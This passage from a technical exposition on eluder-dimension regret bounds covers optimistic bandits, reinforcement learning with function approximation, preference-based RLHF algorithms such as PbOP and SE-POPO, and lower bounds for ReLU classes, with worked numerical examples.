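A learner can nearly reach the lemma's bound, so the large number is not due to a loose counting argument. Suppose there are 50 actions with unrelated values. After $n$ trials of one action, its width is $2\sqrt{\beta/n}$, which stays above 0.1 until the 4,000th trial. A learner that tries each action 4,000 times therefore has 200,000 rounds with a large width, almost exactly the lemma's upper bound.

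The bound is loose because of $\beta$. For a single action with noise of 0.25, an ordinary 95% confidence interval shrinks to a width of 0.1 after about 96 trials. The lemma gives 4,000 because $\beta$ must be large enough to cover five million candidate functions in all rounds at once.

Simulations by Russo and Van Roy show how much this caution can increase regret. They used a linear reward with ten features, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds, and averaged over 5,000 trials. Two published optimistic algorithms had average regrets of 339.7 and 198.7, compared with 97.5 for Thompson sampling. When Russo and Van Roy tuned the size of the optimistic bonus to this problem instead of setting it from the theory, regret fell to 68.9. Optimism worked well here, but the confidence sets from the proofs were too wide. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how regret grows with the dimension and the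 number of rounds than to how many labels to buy.

### Adding up the widths

To turn the lemma into a regret bound, sort the widths from all $T$ rounds from largest to smallest. If the $i$-th largest exceeds $\epsilon$, then at least $i$ rounds have a width above $\epsilon$, and the lemma gives $i\le(4\beta_T/\epsilon^2+1)\,d$. Solving for $\epsilon$ shows that for $i>d$, the $i$-th largest width is at most

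$$2\sqrt{\frac{\beta_T\,d}{i-d}}.$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension at precision $1/T$. The dimension never decreases as the precision gets finer, so this one number covers every $\epsilon$ from $1/T$ upwards. Widths below $1/T$ add up to at most 1 over all rounds, and the $d$ largest widths are at most $C$ each. Because $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt T$ is at most $2\sqrt T$, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t(a_t)\le 1+Cd+4\sqrt{d\,\beta_T\,T}.$$

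The confidence sets can also fail to contain $f^*$, with probability at most $2\delta$. Setting $\delta=1/(2T)$ limits the expected cost of that to $C$ and adds only a logarithm of $T$ to $\beta_T$. Since $\beta_T$ is proportional to the logarithm of the covering number $N$, regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal{F},1/T)\cdot\log N\cdot T},$$

up to logarithmic factors in $T$. The covering number enters through the size of the confidence set, and the eluder dimension through the speed at which the set shrinks. The square root of $T$ comes from the noise, because halving a width takes four times as many observations.

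With $\beta_T$ fixed at 10, $d=50$ and $C=1$, the sum of widths is at most about $51+89\sqrt T$. Regret can't exceed $T$, so the bound is uninformative until about round 8,100. It takes about 800,000 rounds to guarantee an average shortfall below 0.1.

### Linear rewards

For linear functions of $d$ known features, the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are both of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, so the theorem gives regret of order $d\sqrt T\log T$. Yingru Li traces the known rate of $d\sqrt T$ to work on linear bandits from 2008 to 2011, and Russo and Van Roy note that their bound is within a factor of $\log T$ of the best possible.

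The earlier proofs relied on geometry. With linear functions, the confidence set is an ellipsoid that shrinks in the direction of each chosen feature vector, and linear algebra limits how long this shrinking can continue. The counting lemma replaces this argument with one that uses no geometry, and for linear functions the resulting regret bound is almost as tight.

The number of actions doesn't appear in the linear bound. Suppose there are a million actions, ten features and a million rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a learner that treats the actions as unrelated is $\sqrt{10^6\times10^6}=10^6$, which is as bad as the maximum loss in every round, while the linear bound is $10\times\sqrt{10^6}=10{,}000$.

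The theorem also covers generalized linear models, which apply an increasing function $g$ to a linear function. The Bradley-Terry model is an example, with the logistic function as $g$. Regret is then of order $r\,d\sqrt T\log(rT)$, where $r$ is the steepest slope of $g$ divided by its shallowest. This slightly improved on the best bound known for such models when Russo and Van Roy published it. Earlier work needed a separate analysis to extend results from linear to generalized linear models, whereas Russo and Van Roy only had to recalculate the eluder dimension.

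### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses the fact that the confidence set contains the true function, but it does not show how to search the set. An optimistic learner has to find the action and the function that together give the highest value, and every past action constrains which functions it may consider.

A computer could check every function in a class of five million. Suppose the class instead has $10^{20}$ functions and the same eluder dimension. At the same noise and $\delta$, $\beta$ rises from 10 to about 25, and the main term of the regret bound grows by only 60%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. The time for a brute-force search is proportional to the class size itself, so checking every function takes 20 trillion times as long.

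A more efficient search may exist for a particular class, but the theorem does not provide one. Russo and Van Roy acknowledge this difficulty for optimistic learners. Thompson sampling avoids it when the learner can sample from the posterior.

### From single actions to whole episodes

In a problem with several steps, an action also affects which states come next, so the learner has to predict more than the immediate reward. Researchers have extended the argument to these problems by applying the eluder dimension to different things the learner might predict.

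Osband and Van Roy apply the eluder dimension to models of the environment, with one function class for rewards and another for transitions between states. Before each episode, their algorithm draws a complete model from the posterior and follows the best policy under that model. An episode's expected regret equals the sum of the model's one-step errors along the states the learner visits. The widths of the confidence sets bound these errors, so the counting argument applies again. Because the learner updates its confidence sets only between episodes, the factor in the lemma becomes $4\beta_T/\epsilon^2+H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

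The resulting regret bound has one term for rewards and one for transitions, each with the same square-root form as before, except that $T$ now counts steps. The transition term also includes a constant that measures how strongly future reward depends on the expected next state. If a small error in predicting the next state can greatly reduce the reward over the rest of the episode, this constant is large and so is the bound. Osband and Van Roy assume that the learner can sample exactly from the posterior and plan in a known model, and they acknowledge that both may require lengthy computation.

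Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, do not use a model. Their function class contains candidate value functions, which give the total reward still to come after taking an action in a state. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a function to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then adds the width as a bonus for uncertainty. The learner takes the action with the highest sum of fitted value and bonus.

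This creates a difficulty that single-action problems don't have. The algorithm estimates the value of the next state from the same data it is fitting, so the errors are not independent noise. The proof has to cover every value estimate the algorithm might produce, including the bonus, which depends on the entire data set. Wang and colleagues simplify the bonus by keeping only a sample of the data, favoring points where some pair of functions differs unusually strongly relative to their total difference. They prove that the eluder dimension limits how many such points can exist.

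Their regret grows in proportion to the eluder dimension rather than to its square root. For linear functions, it is of order $d^2H\sqrt T$, a factor of $d$ worse than the best bound known at the time, which was for an intractable algorithm. They also need the strong assumption that averaging any function of the next state over the transitions and adding the reward gives a function in the class.

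Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, weakened this assumption and improved the bound by measuring a different quantity. A candidate value function $f$ makes a prediction at every step $h$, and these predictions should agree with each other. The Bellman residual is the amount by which they don't:

$$f_h(s,a)-\Big(r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

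Suppose a candidate predicts a total reward of 0.8 from some state and action, the immediate reward is 0.1, and the candidate's predictions for the next state average 0.5. The residual is then 0.8 − (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.2. The true optimal value function has a residual of zero everywhere.

The Bellman-eluder dimension is the eluder dimension of these residuals, with probability distributions over states and actions replacing single inputs and the average residual under a distribution replacing the value at a point. A new distribution is independent of earlier ones if some candidate has a small average residual under each earlier one but a large average residual under the new one. In a huge state space, the learner may never see the same state twice, but it can still estimate an average over the states that a policy visits.

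Residuals are the right quantity because they add up to the regret. When an optimistic learner follows the policy that a candidate recommends, its expected loss is at most the sum of that candidate's average residuals along the way. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, called GOLF, keeps all candidates whose residuals on past data are small and follows the one that promises the most reward from the starting state. A version of the counting lemma for distributions then gives regret of order

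$$H\sqrt{d\,K\log N}$$

over $K$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the Bellman-eluder dimension and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. This restores the square root of the dimension. The class still has to satisfy a closure condition, but now only for next-step functions that belong to the class themselves.

Under that condition, the Bellman-eluder dimension is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension of the value functions, and it can be far smaller. Jin and colleagues construct problems in which it is at most 5 while the ordinary dimension is arbitrarily large. They also note that, in general, no efficient method can solve the optimistic step. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) applies the Bellman-eluder dimension to learning from human feedback.

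## What changes when the feedback is a preference?

A learner that compares trajectories learns much less from each episode than one that observes rewards. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift, so the learner can't find the value of a single policy from any amount of data, only how it compares with others. It can't run GOLF directly because the Bellman residuals include the observed reward. Chen and colleagues add that people may judge a trajectory as a whole, in which case the best action can depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

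The learner also receives a single bit for two whole trajectories, and that bit is noisy and doesn't show which steps mattered. Near a tie, the Bradley-Terry probability changes by about 0.25 per unit of reward difference, while the bit has a standard deviation of 0.5. One comparison therefore gives about as much information as observing the reward difference with noise of standard deviation 2. The learner needs about 64 comparisons to match one direct observation with noise of standard deviation 0.25.

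### Functions of two trajectories

The shift disappears if the learner estimates preference probabilities instead of rewards. Each function $f$ in the class then gives a probability $f(\tau,\tau')$ that a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$, with $f(\tau,\tau')+f(\tau',\tau)=1$. The input is now a pair of trajectories instead of a single action. The confidence set, the width and the counting lemma carry over unchanged, because none of them depends on what an input is.

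The eluder dimension can change a lot, however, because there are many more pairs than trajectories. 100 trajectories give 4,950 pairs, and if preferences for different pairs are unrelated, the dimension is 4,950 at fine precision. It is far smaller if a hidden reward determines the preferences. We can draw each trajectory as a point and join two points with a line once we know the preference probability for that pair. If the link function is known, each line gives a difference in reward. These differences add up along a path, so the probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the probability for A against C. A new comparison is informative only if it joins two separate groups of points, which can happen at most 99 times. Knowing the values only approximately adds a logarithmic factor, and the shape of the link function adds another factor, which is the main problem.

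### PbOP, step by step

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning), learns the preference function and the environment's transitions together. At the start of episode $k$, it fits the preference function by least squares to the bits so far, where $o_t$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory:

$$\hat f_k=\arg\min_f\sum_{t<k}\big(f(\tau_t,\tau_t')-o_t\big)^2.$$

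The confidence set has the same form as before, with past pairs in place of past actions. Here $\beta=8\log(2KN/\delta)$, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $N$ is the covering number. The preference bonus $b_k(\tau,\tau')$ is the width of this set at the pair $(\tau,\tau')$.

The second regression fits the transition model. Each candidate model predicts a distribution over next states, and PbOP tests it with functions $V$ that give each state a number between 0 and 1. The test compares the model's predicted average of $V$ at the next state with $V$ at the state the learner reached. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the natural choice of $V$ is the current estimate of future reward. PbOP has no such estimate, so for each state and action it uses the $V$ on which the remaining models disagree most. If the chance of reaching some state is 30% under one model and 60% under another, a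 $V$ that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere shows a disagreement of 0.3. The transition bonus $c_k(\tau)$ adds up these largest disagreements over the steps of a trajectory.

PbOP then discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats. A policy $\pi$ stays in the set $\mathcal S_k$ if, for every policy $\pi_0$,

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat f_k(\tau,\tau_0)+b_k(\tau,\tau_0)+c_k(\tau)+c_k(\tau_0)\big]\ge\tfrac12,$$

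where $\tau$ comes from $\pi$ and $\tau_0$ from $\pi_0$, both under the fitted transition model. A policy with an estimated 42% chance of beating its toughest rival stays if the bonuses total 0.1. At 35% it goes. (Checking a policy against every other policy is a large part of why nobody can run PbOP.)

Finally, PbOP picks the pair of policies in $\mathcal S_k$ with the largest expected total bonus, runs each policy once, and asks for a comparison. It has to choose them as a pair because comparing a policy with itself may teach the learner nothing. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces the same trajectory $\tau$ both times, and $f(\tau,\tau)=\tfrac12$ for every function in the class.

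PbOP runs the most uncertain pair of policies instead of the two that look best, and this uncertainty bounds the regret. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\pi$ one of the two that PbOP runs. Because $\pi$ passed the test against $\pi^*$, its estimated chance of winning is below ½ by at most the bonuses, and the estimate is off by at most the same amount. So the shortfall of $\pi$ is at most twice the uncertainty of the pair $(\pi,\pi^*)$. With high probability $\pi^*$ is also in $\mathcal S_k$, so PbOP could have chosen that pair, and the pair it chose is at least as uncertain. The counting lemma then limits how long the chosen pairs can stay uncertain.

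### How good is the bound?

Up to logarithmic factors, Chen and colleagues prove that the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_P\,H\,K\log N_P}+\sqrt{d_T\,K\log N_T},$$

where $d_P$ and $N_P$ are the eluder dimension and covering number for transitions, and $d_T$ and $N_T$ are those for preferences. The costs of learning the two functions add up instead of multiplying, and the number of states doesn't appear.

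This regret measures lost win probability, not lost reward. A policy that $\pi^*$ beats 90% of the time adds 0.4 to the regret per episode, and no policy can add more than 0.5. The comparison requires a $\pi^*$ that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that such a policy always exists if policies can randomize. When people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy that picks each with probability one third wins exactly half the time against any opponent. Wang and colleagues call such a policy a von Neumann winner, and social choice theorists have studied the same idea as maximal lotteries.

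When the transitions are linear in $p$ known features and the preferences are linear in $q$ known features, the upper bound on regret becomes $p\sqrt{HK}+q\sqrt K$. Chen and colleagues also show that every algorithm has regret of at least order $p\sqrt K+q\sqrt K$ on some problem. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the transition term, which is 10 for episodes of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper bound can be tightened.

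Their lower bound comes from a problem in which the learner observes only whether each trajectory succeeds or fails. This learner can simulate comparisons by running two policies, reporting the successful one as preferred, and flipping a coin if both succeed or both fail. If the policies succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the first is preferred with probability $(0.8-0.5+1)/2=0.65$. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can therefore also solve the success-or-failure problem, so the difficulty of that problem carries over to learning from comparisons.

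Suppose people compare all pairs among $n$ trajectories instead of comparing two trajectories at a time. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$, but the transition term stays the same.

PbOP took the idea of a set of near-optimal policies from Saha, Pacchiano and Lee's *Dueling RL* (2021), which treats small tables of states and actions and is named after dueling bandits, the one-step version of the problem. *Dueling RL* assumes that preferences follow the logistic model with a reward that is linear in known features of the trajectory, and its bound grows polynomially with the size of the table. PbOP replaces the table with a function class and covers these logistic preferences as a special case. Its more general theorem adds little for a small table, but the earlier bound is nearly vacuous when the state space is large.

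### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang and colleagues instead put an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface supplies the algorithm with estimated rewards, so their approach needs no new learning algorithm.

The interface first runs a random policy to get a baseline trajectory $\tau_0$ and keeps a confidence set of reward functions. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$. If they do, it returns that value without requesting any comparisons. If they don't, it collects $m$ comparisons of $\tau$ with $\tau_0$, inverts the link function at the average result to estimate the difference, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit. The estimated rewards are all off by the constant $r(\tau_0)$, which doesn't affect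 which policy is best.

The trajectories that trigger comparisons form an eluder sequence, so there are at most $\bar d$ of them, where $\bar d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class with shifts included. The estimates must be accurate enough that $\bar d$ small errors don't add up to a large one, which makes $m$ proportional to $\bar d$ as well. Up to logarithms, the total number of comparisons is

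$$\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{\alpha^2\epsilon_0^2},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the accuracy the interface works to and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function. The number of episodes is the same as for the ordinary algorithm with real rewards. However many episodes that algorithm runs, the number of comparisons stays within this bound, so Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences are not much harder than rewards.

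The constants and assumptions weaken that conclusion. With $\bar d=50$ and $\epsilon_0=0.1$, the formula gives about 6.5 million comparisons if reward differences never exceed 1, and 5.7 billion if they can reach 5. The proof also requires $m$ independent answers about the same two trajectories. Wang and colleagues doubt that one person would independently rank several copies of the same two items, so in practice the answers would have to come from many people.

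Including shifts can make the reward class more complex. For linear rewards the effect is negligible, because a shift is just one more feature that always equals 1, and $d$ features become $d+1$. For a general reward class $\mathcal R$ with values between 0 and $H$, Wang and colleagues prove only that

$$\dim_E(\overline{\mathcal R},\epsilon)\le O\!\left(\frac{H\,\dim_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon/2)^{1.5}}{\epsilon}\right),$$

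where $\overline{\mathcal R}$ is the class with shifts. The proof takes a long eluder sequence for $\overline{\mathcal R}$, in which each function has its own shift, and sorts the shifts into narrow bins. Functions in the same bin have almost the same shift, so subtracting it leaves a sequence for $\mathcal R$, whose length the original dimension limits. The number of bins accounts for the extra factor. For $H=1$, a dimension of 50 and a precision of 0.1, and without constants, the bound on the new dimension is about 3,500. Since the number of comparisons depends on the square of this dimension, it could be about 5,000 times as large as without the shift.

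Many of these comparisons come from treating the learning algorithm as a black box. Wang and colleagues also modify an existing optimistic algorithm directly. Their version chooses the policy and reward function that maximize the predicted value minus $r(\tau_0)$, which cancels the shift. The bound on the number of comparisons is then linear in $\bar d$, whereas it was cubic for the interface with a similar algorithm. But the bound also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn, because the modified algorithm requires a comparison in every round.

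### The flat ends of the logistic curve

All these bounds get worse when the link function is nearly flat somewhere, and to some extent this is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which people always prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. One action is a gamble that leads to the first or third outcome with equal probability, and another always leads to the second. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit these preferences and make the gamble better on average, but rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit equally well and make the safe action better. If people never make mistakes, comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes. The learner can infer the size of a reward difference only from how often people choose the worse outcome. It also has to know the link function, because the same probabilities can imply different rewards, and so different best actions,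 under different link functions.

With the logistic function, mistakes become rare quickly. The slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0 and about 0.0066 at a difference of 5. Let $r$ again be the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest, here over the possible reward differences:

| Largest reward difference | Chance of preferring the better one | $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
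| 3 | 95% | 5.5 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 | 30 million |

For preferences that apply such a link to a linear function of $d$ features, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by order $d\,r^2$, up to logarithms. The factor $r$ is squared because the definition adds up squared differences in probability. The same difference in reward changes the probability up to $r$ times less where the curve is flat than where it is steep, so the squared difference is up to $r^2$ times smaller. Two functions can therefore disagree strongly about rewards on many pairs before the total exceeds the threshold. With ten features and reward differences up to 5, $r$ is about 38, and the bound on the dimension rises from about 10 to about 14,000. The regret bound grows by a factor of $r$, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes about 1,400 times as many rounds.

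The factor of 1,400 overstates how little the learner gets from such a comparison. When a person prefers one response 99.3% of the time, the bit hardly varies, so the learner can estimate its average precisely. After accounting for this low variance, a comparison at a reward difference of 5 carries 1/38 as much information about that difference as a comparison at a tie. Least squares doesn't account for the variance, because it gives every bit the same weight however predictable it is.

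Large differences in reward between responses are common for language models. If a question has one correct answer, people will almost always prefer it to a wrong one, and under the Bradley-Terry model this implies a large difference in reward.

### Choosing a better opponent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to how algorithms choose the responses to compare. Several earlier algorithms draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. As training improves the current policy, its response wins nearly every time, so the comparisons stop being informative.

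Suppose two responses are better than the opponent's by 6 and by 8. They win 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. Each response needs about 2,400 comparisons with the opponent's for this gap to reach two standard errors. If the two responses are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and about three comparisons are enough by the same standard.

A learner has no good opponent at the start. SE-POPO, the algorithm from the 2025 paper, builds one in stages. In each stage it trains a new policy against a fixed opponent, which is the reference policy in the first stage and the previous stage's trained policy after that. It uses an optimistic estimate of the new policy's chance of beating the opponent, whereas earlier methods used an optimistic estimate of the reward.

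Training against a weak opponent can still improve the policy. If the best response would almost always beat the opponent, a policy that nearly matches this win rate must be clearly better than the opponent, even if it is far from the best. If a response is better than the opponent's by at most 1, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win probability, where $R$ is the largest possible difference in reward. This bound has no exponential factor. Otherwise, if the response is better by more than 1, the stage has improved on the opponent by at least that much. After about $R$ stages, the opponent is within 1 of the best response on nearly all prompts, and one more stage produces a near-optimal policy.

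SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR^7/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithms and the log of the class size, to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Each stage can fail on a small fraction of prompts. These failures accumulate over $R$ stages, and each can lower the reward by up to $R$, which explains most of the exponent in $R^7$. This sample bound was the first for Bradley-Terry preferences that is polynomial in $R$. Xie and colleagues had asked whether one was possible.

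The factor $R^7$ is still large: at $R=5$ it is about 78,000, compared with 1,400 for $r^2$. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than $r^2$ only when $R$ exceeds about 9. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, which Bradley-Terry probabilities generally are not. The version for general classes replaces $d$ with a quantity related to the eluder dimension, which could itself grow quickly with the reward range.

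An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some support to the advice about opponents. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on pairs of responses from the current policy and the other on pairs that always included a response from the initial policy. A reward model made the comparisons. After the second round, both versions beat the initial policy about 87% of the time, but the average reward was higher with the current policy as opponent (−3.35) than with the initial one (−4.09). The version trained against the initial policy already beat it most of the time, so it had little more to learn from those comparisons.

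### Localizing the eluder dimension

Another option is to keep the algorithm simple and improve the analysis. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, first prove that for logistic models the usual eluder dimension can be exponentially large in $S$. Here $S$ bounds the length of the weight vector, and so limits how far the model can go into the flat part of the curve. A proof that relies on the usual dimension therefore cannot entirely avoid an exponential factor. But the theorem's constants are small, so it guarantees a dimension larger than the number of features only when $S$ is in the hundreds. It doesn't establish how large the factor must be for reward differences of 5.

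The usual definition takes the longest sequence over every precision from $\epsilon$ upwards. At coarse precisions, the sequence can use functions that are very different from the true one, including functions that put an input on the steep part of the curve when it belongs on the flat part. The localized eluder dimension considers only precisions between $\epsilon$ and a cap $\sigma$. It also measures each function by how much its log loss exceeds that of the true function, and log loss accounts for the low noise in nearly certain outcomes.

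If the cap is small enough, every function in the sequence is close to the true one, and the slope at each input is close to the true slope. The class then behaves like a linear one, and its localized dimension is of order $d$ times a logarithm. For the logistic function, the cap must be about $e^{-S}/12$.

The proof treats the remaining rounds separately. A version of the counting lemma limits the number of rounds in which the learner's function is worse than the true one by more than $\sigma$. There can be about $e^S$ of them, multiplied by the dimension and the confidence radius, but this number hardly grows with the total number of rounds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of $S$, regret over $n$ rounds is of order

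$$d\sqrt{\eta^*n}+d^2e^S,$$

where $\eta^*\le1$ is the average cost of the best action. The exponential factor no longer multiplies the term that grows with $\sqrt n$.

This is an improvement for long runs. But with ten features and $S=5$, the second term remains the larger one until at least two million rounds, which is 100 times the 20,000 labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

Bakhtiari and colleagues prove this for a learner that observes the cost of each action rather than preferences. Comparisons with one fixed response to each prompt fit their setting if we count a loss as a cost of 1 and a win as 0. The regret is then lost win probability. Converting it to lost reward requires dividing by the slope, which brings back the exponential factor when the fixed response is weak. SE-POPO addresses this step by changing the opponent.

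### Several imperfect sources

So far, every comparison has come from a single source whose only errors are random. In practice, several annotators and reward models provide the labels, and they disagree systematically. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives labels from $M$ sources in each of $K$ episodes. Each source may deviate from the ideal preference probabilities by a total of at most $\omega$ over all episodes.

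Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the function classes. They prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms. With $K=10{,}000$ episodes, $M=4$ sources and $\omega=10$, the terms are 50 and 10. Adding sources averages out random noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the sources share.

Pooling the labels can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic learner that ignores the deviations has regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, or 1,000 in this example. The learner's confidence set allows only for random noise, so a small bias can push the true function out of the set. The learner then follows the wrong function for many episodes. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, because a biased label does the most damage there.

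The budget is much stricter than it looks, because a total of 10 over 10,000 episodes allows an average deviation of only 0.001 in the preference probability. If a source's preference probability is 75% where the ideal is 70% in every episode, $\omega$ is 500. It grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the guaranteed bound on average regret never falls below 0.05, however many labels the learner collects.

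## Is the eluder dimension small for neural networks?

The regret bounds above are useful only when the eluder dimension is small. It is small for linear functions of known features, and for such functions passed through a link function that is never too flat. But reward models are neural networks, and the eluder dimension can be exponentially large even for a network with a single unit.

### One unit and ten billion directions

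A rectified linear unit (ReLU) takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and returns the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x)=\max\big(\langle\theta,x\rangle+b,\;0\big).$$

Let the input $x$ be any vector of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let the parameters satisfy $\|\theta\|^2+b^2\le R^2$. Li and colleagues proved that for every precision $\epsilon$ below $R/4$, the eluder dimension of this class is at least

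$$\left(\frac{R}{4\epsilon}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With $R=1$, $\epsilon=1/40$ and $d=20$, that is $10^{10}$, even though the unit has only 21 parameters. A linear class with 21 features would have a dimension well under a thousand at this precision.

To see where the ten billion comes from, pick a direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) and consider the function

$$f_u(x)=\tfrac12\max\big(\langle u,x\rangle-0.95,\;0\big).$$

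It equals 1/40 at $x=u$, falls to 0 about 18 degrees away from $u$, and stays 0 beyond that. If we choose many directions, each at least 18 degrees from all the others, and define one such function for each, then every function is 0 at every direction except its own. Because the directions don't have to be nearly orthogonal, at least ten billion of them fit in 20 dimensions.

If the learner has tried a billion of these directions and found 0 each time, the function could still be 0 everywhere, or it could have its bump at a direction the learner hasn't tried. So every new direction is independent of the earlier ones. A single ReLU is therefore enough to produce the problem of finding one good action among $n$. The covering number again doesn't reflect the difficulty, since its logarithm is only about 100 for this class.

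Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved that the dimension is exponential in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They state a larger exponent, $d-1$ instead of $d/2$, but their proof places the directions only $\epsilon$ apart. Bumps of height $\epsilon$ reach neighboring directions unless the directions are about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ apart, and that spacing gives roughly Li and colleagues' exponent.

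A single leaky ReLU avoids the problem because it has a small positive slope below zero, so it is never flat. But Dong and colleagues point out that a two-layer network can combine a few leaky units into an ordinary ReLU. For example, if the slope below zero is 0.1, then $\text{leaky}(z)+0.1\,\text{leaky}(-z)$ is $0.99z$ for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$.

Any larger network that can reproduce a single ReLU has an eluder dimension at least as large. For a unit with 4,096 inputs, the formula gives $10^{2048}$ at the same precision. The theorem assumes that every vector in the unit ball is a possible input. If the actual inputs lie in a small part of the ball, the dimension could be much smaller.

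### What happens to the regret bound

Russo and Van Roy's theorem uses the eluder dimension at precision $1/T$. For a ReLU with 20 inputs and $R=1$, this dimension is at least $(T/4)^{10}$, or about $10^{24}$ after $T = 1{,}000$ rounds. Since the dimension grows much faster than the number of rounds, the theorem's regret bound always stays above the largest possible regret.

We can still get a meaningful bound by using a coarser precision. At a precision of 1/40, the widths below 1/40 add at most 0.025 to the average regret, and the dimension in the other term can be as low as ten billion. With $\beta_T=10$, that other term adds $4\sqrt{10^{11}/T}$, which takes 160 trillion rounds to fall to 0.1.

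Finding the right direction is no easier with preferences. If the learner compares each direction with a fixed response of reward 0, the Bradley-Terry probability that the direction is preferred is 0.506 for the right direction and 0.5 for all the others. Even at the right direction, it takes about 25,600 comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors.

### Small eluder dimension without linearity

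Parities have a small eluder dimension, but representing them as linear functions takes many features. Li and colleagues proved that it still takes many features with a link function, using a generalized notion of rank. For a link function $\sigma$, the rank of a class is the smallest number of shared features $\phi(x)$ that lets every function in the class be written as $\sigma(\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle)$. This matters because if only classes of small rank had a small eluder dimension, the theory would add nothing to what was already known about generalized linear models.

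But the parities on $d$ bits have a rank of at least $2^{d/2}-1$ for every increasing link function whose slope is at most 1.

The proof turns the link function into a threshold. Suppose $k$ features and an increasing $\sigma$ reproduce all the parities, written as values of 1 and −1. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, each parity is 1 when its linear function is above some cutoff and −1 when it is below. If we add a constant feature whose weight accounts for the cutoff, every parity is the sign of a linear function of $k+1$ features. As before, this means $k+1$ must be at least $2^{d/2}$.

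The ReLU class shows the opposite gap, with a rank of at most $d+1$ and an exponential eluder dimension, so either measure can be much larger than the other. It is less clear how much this difference helps in practice, because nobody expects human preferences to look like parities. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) argues that the eluder dimension and similar conditions essentially work for generalized linear models.

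### Does a large value mean that learning is hard?

The ReLU bumps are hard for any algorithm to learn. Suppose the hidden direction is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. The learner gets a positive reward only if its action is within 18 degrees of that direction, and in 20 dimensions a region of this size covers about one forty-billionth of the sphere. Even without noise, an algorithm therefore needs about 20 billion attempts for an even chance of seeing a single positive reward.

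Dong and colleagues proved that finding the global optimum takes exponentially many samples for this class. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for regret, which must grow in proportion to $T$ until the number of rounds is exponential in $d$. No better algorithm or analysis can avoid these lower bounds unless the class or the goal changes.

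If the bumps are turned upside down, the reward is 0 everywhere except around the hidden direction, where it dips to −1/40. The eluder dimension stays the same, because its definition uses only the differences between functions, but the problem becomes trivial. The dip extends only 18 degrees from the hidden direction, so at least one of any two opposite actions has reward 0, which is the best possible. The learner tries one of them and switches to the other if the reward is negative.

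Upside-down ReLU rewards are concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never goes above the graph. Foster and colleagues note that the eluder dimension is exponential for concave rewards in general, although a result by Lattimore gives regret of order $d^{2.5}\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The eluder bound is therefore loose here. For $d=20$, ignoring constants and logarithms, Lattimore's bound is better than the trivial bound after about three million rounds.

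Sparse linear rewards are a case in between. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 weights is nonzero. The eluder dimension is still of order 1,024, but without noise the learner can find the weight in ten queries by trying an action that uses half of the coordinates, checking whether the reward is zero, and repeating this on the half that contains the weight. This search fails when rewards are noisy, and Dong and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $d$ samples for that case. Human comparisons are noisy, so the large eluder dimension better reflects how many of them a learner needs.

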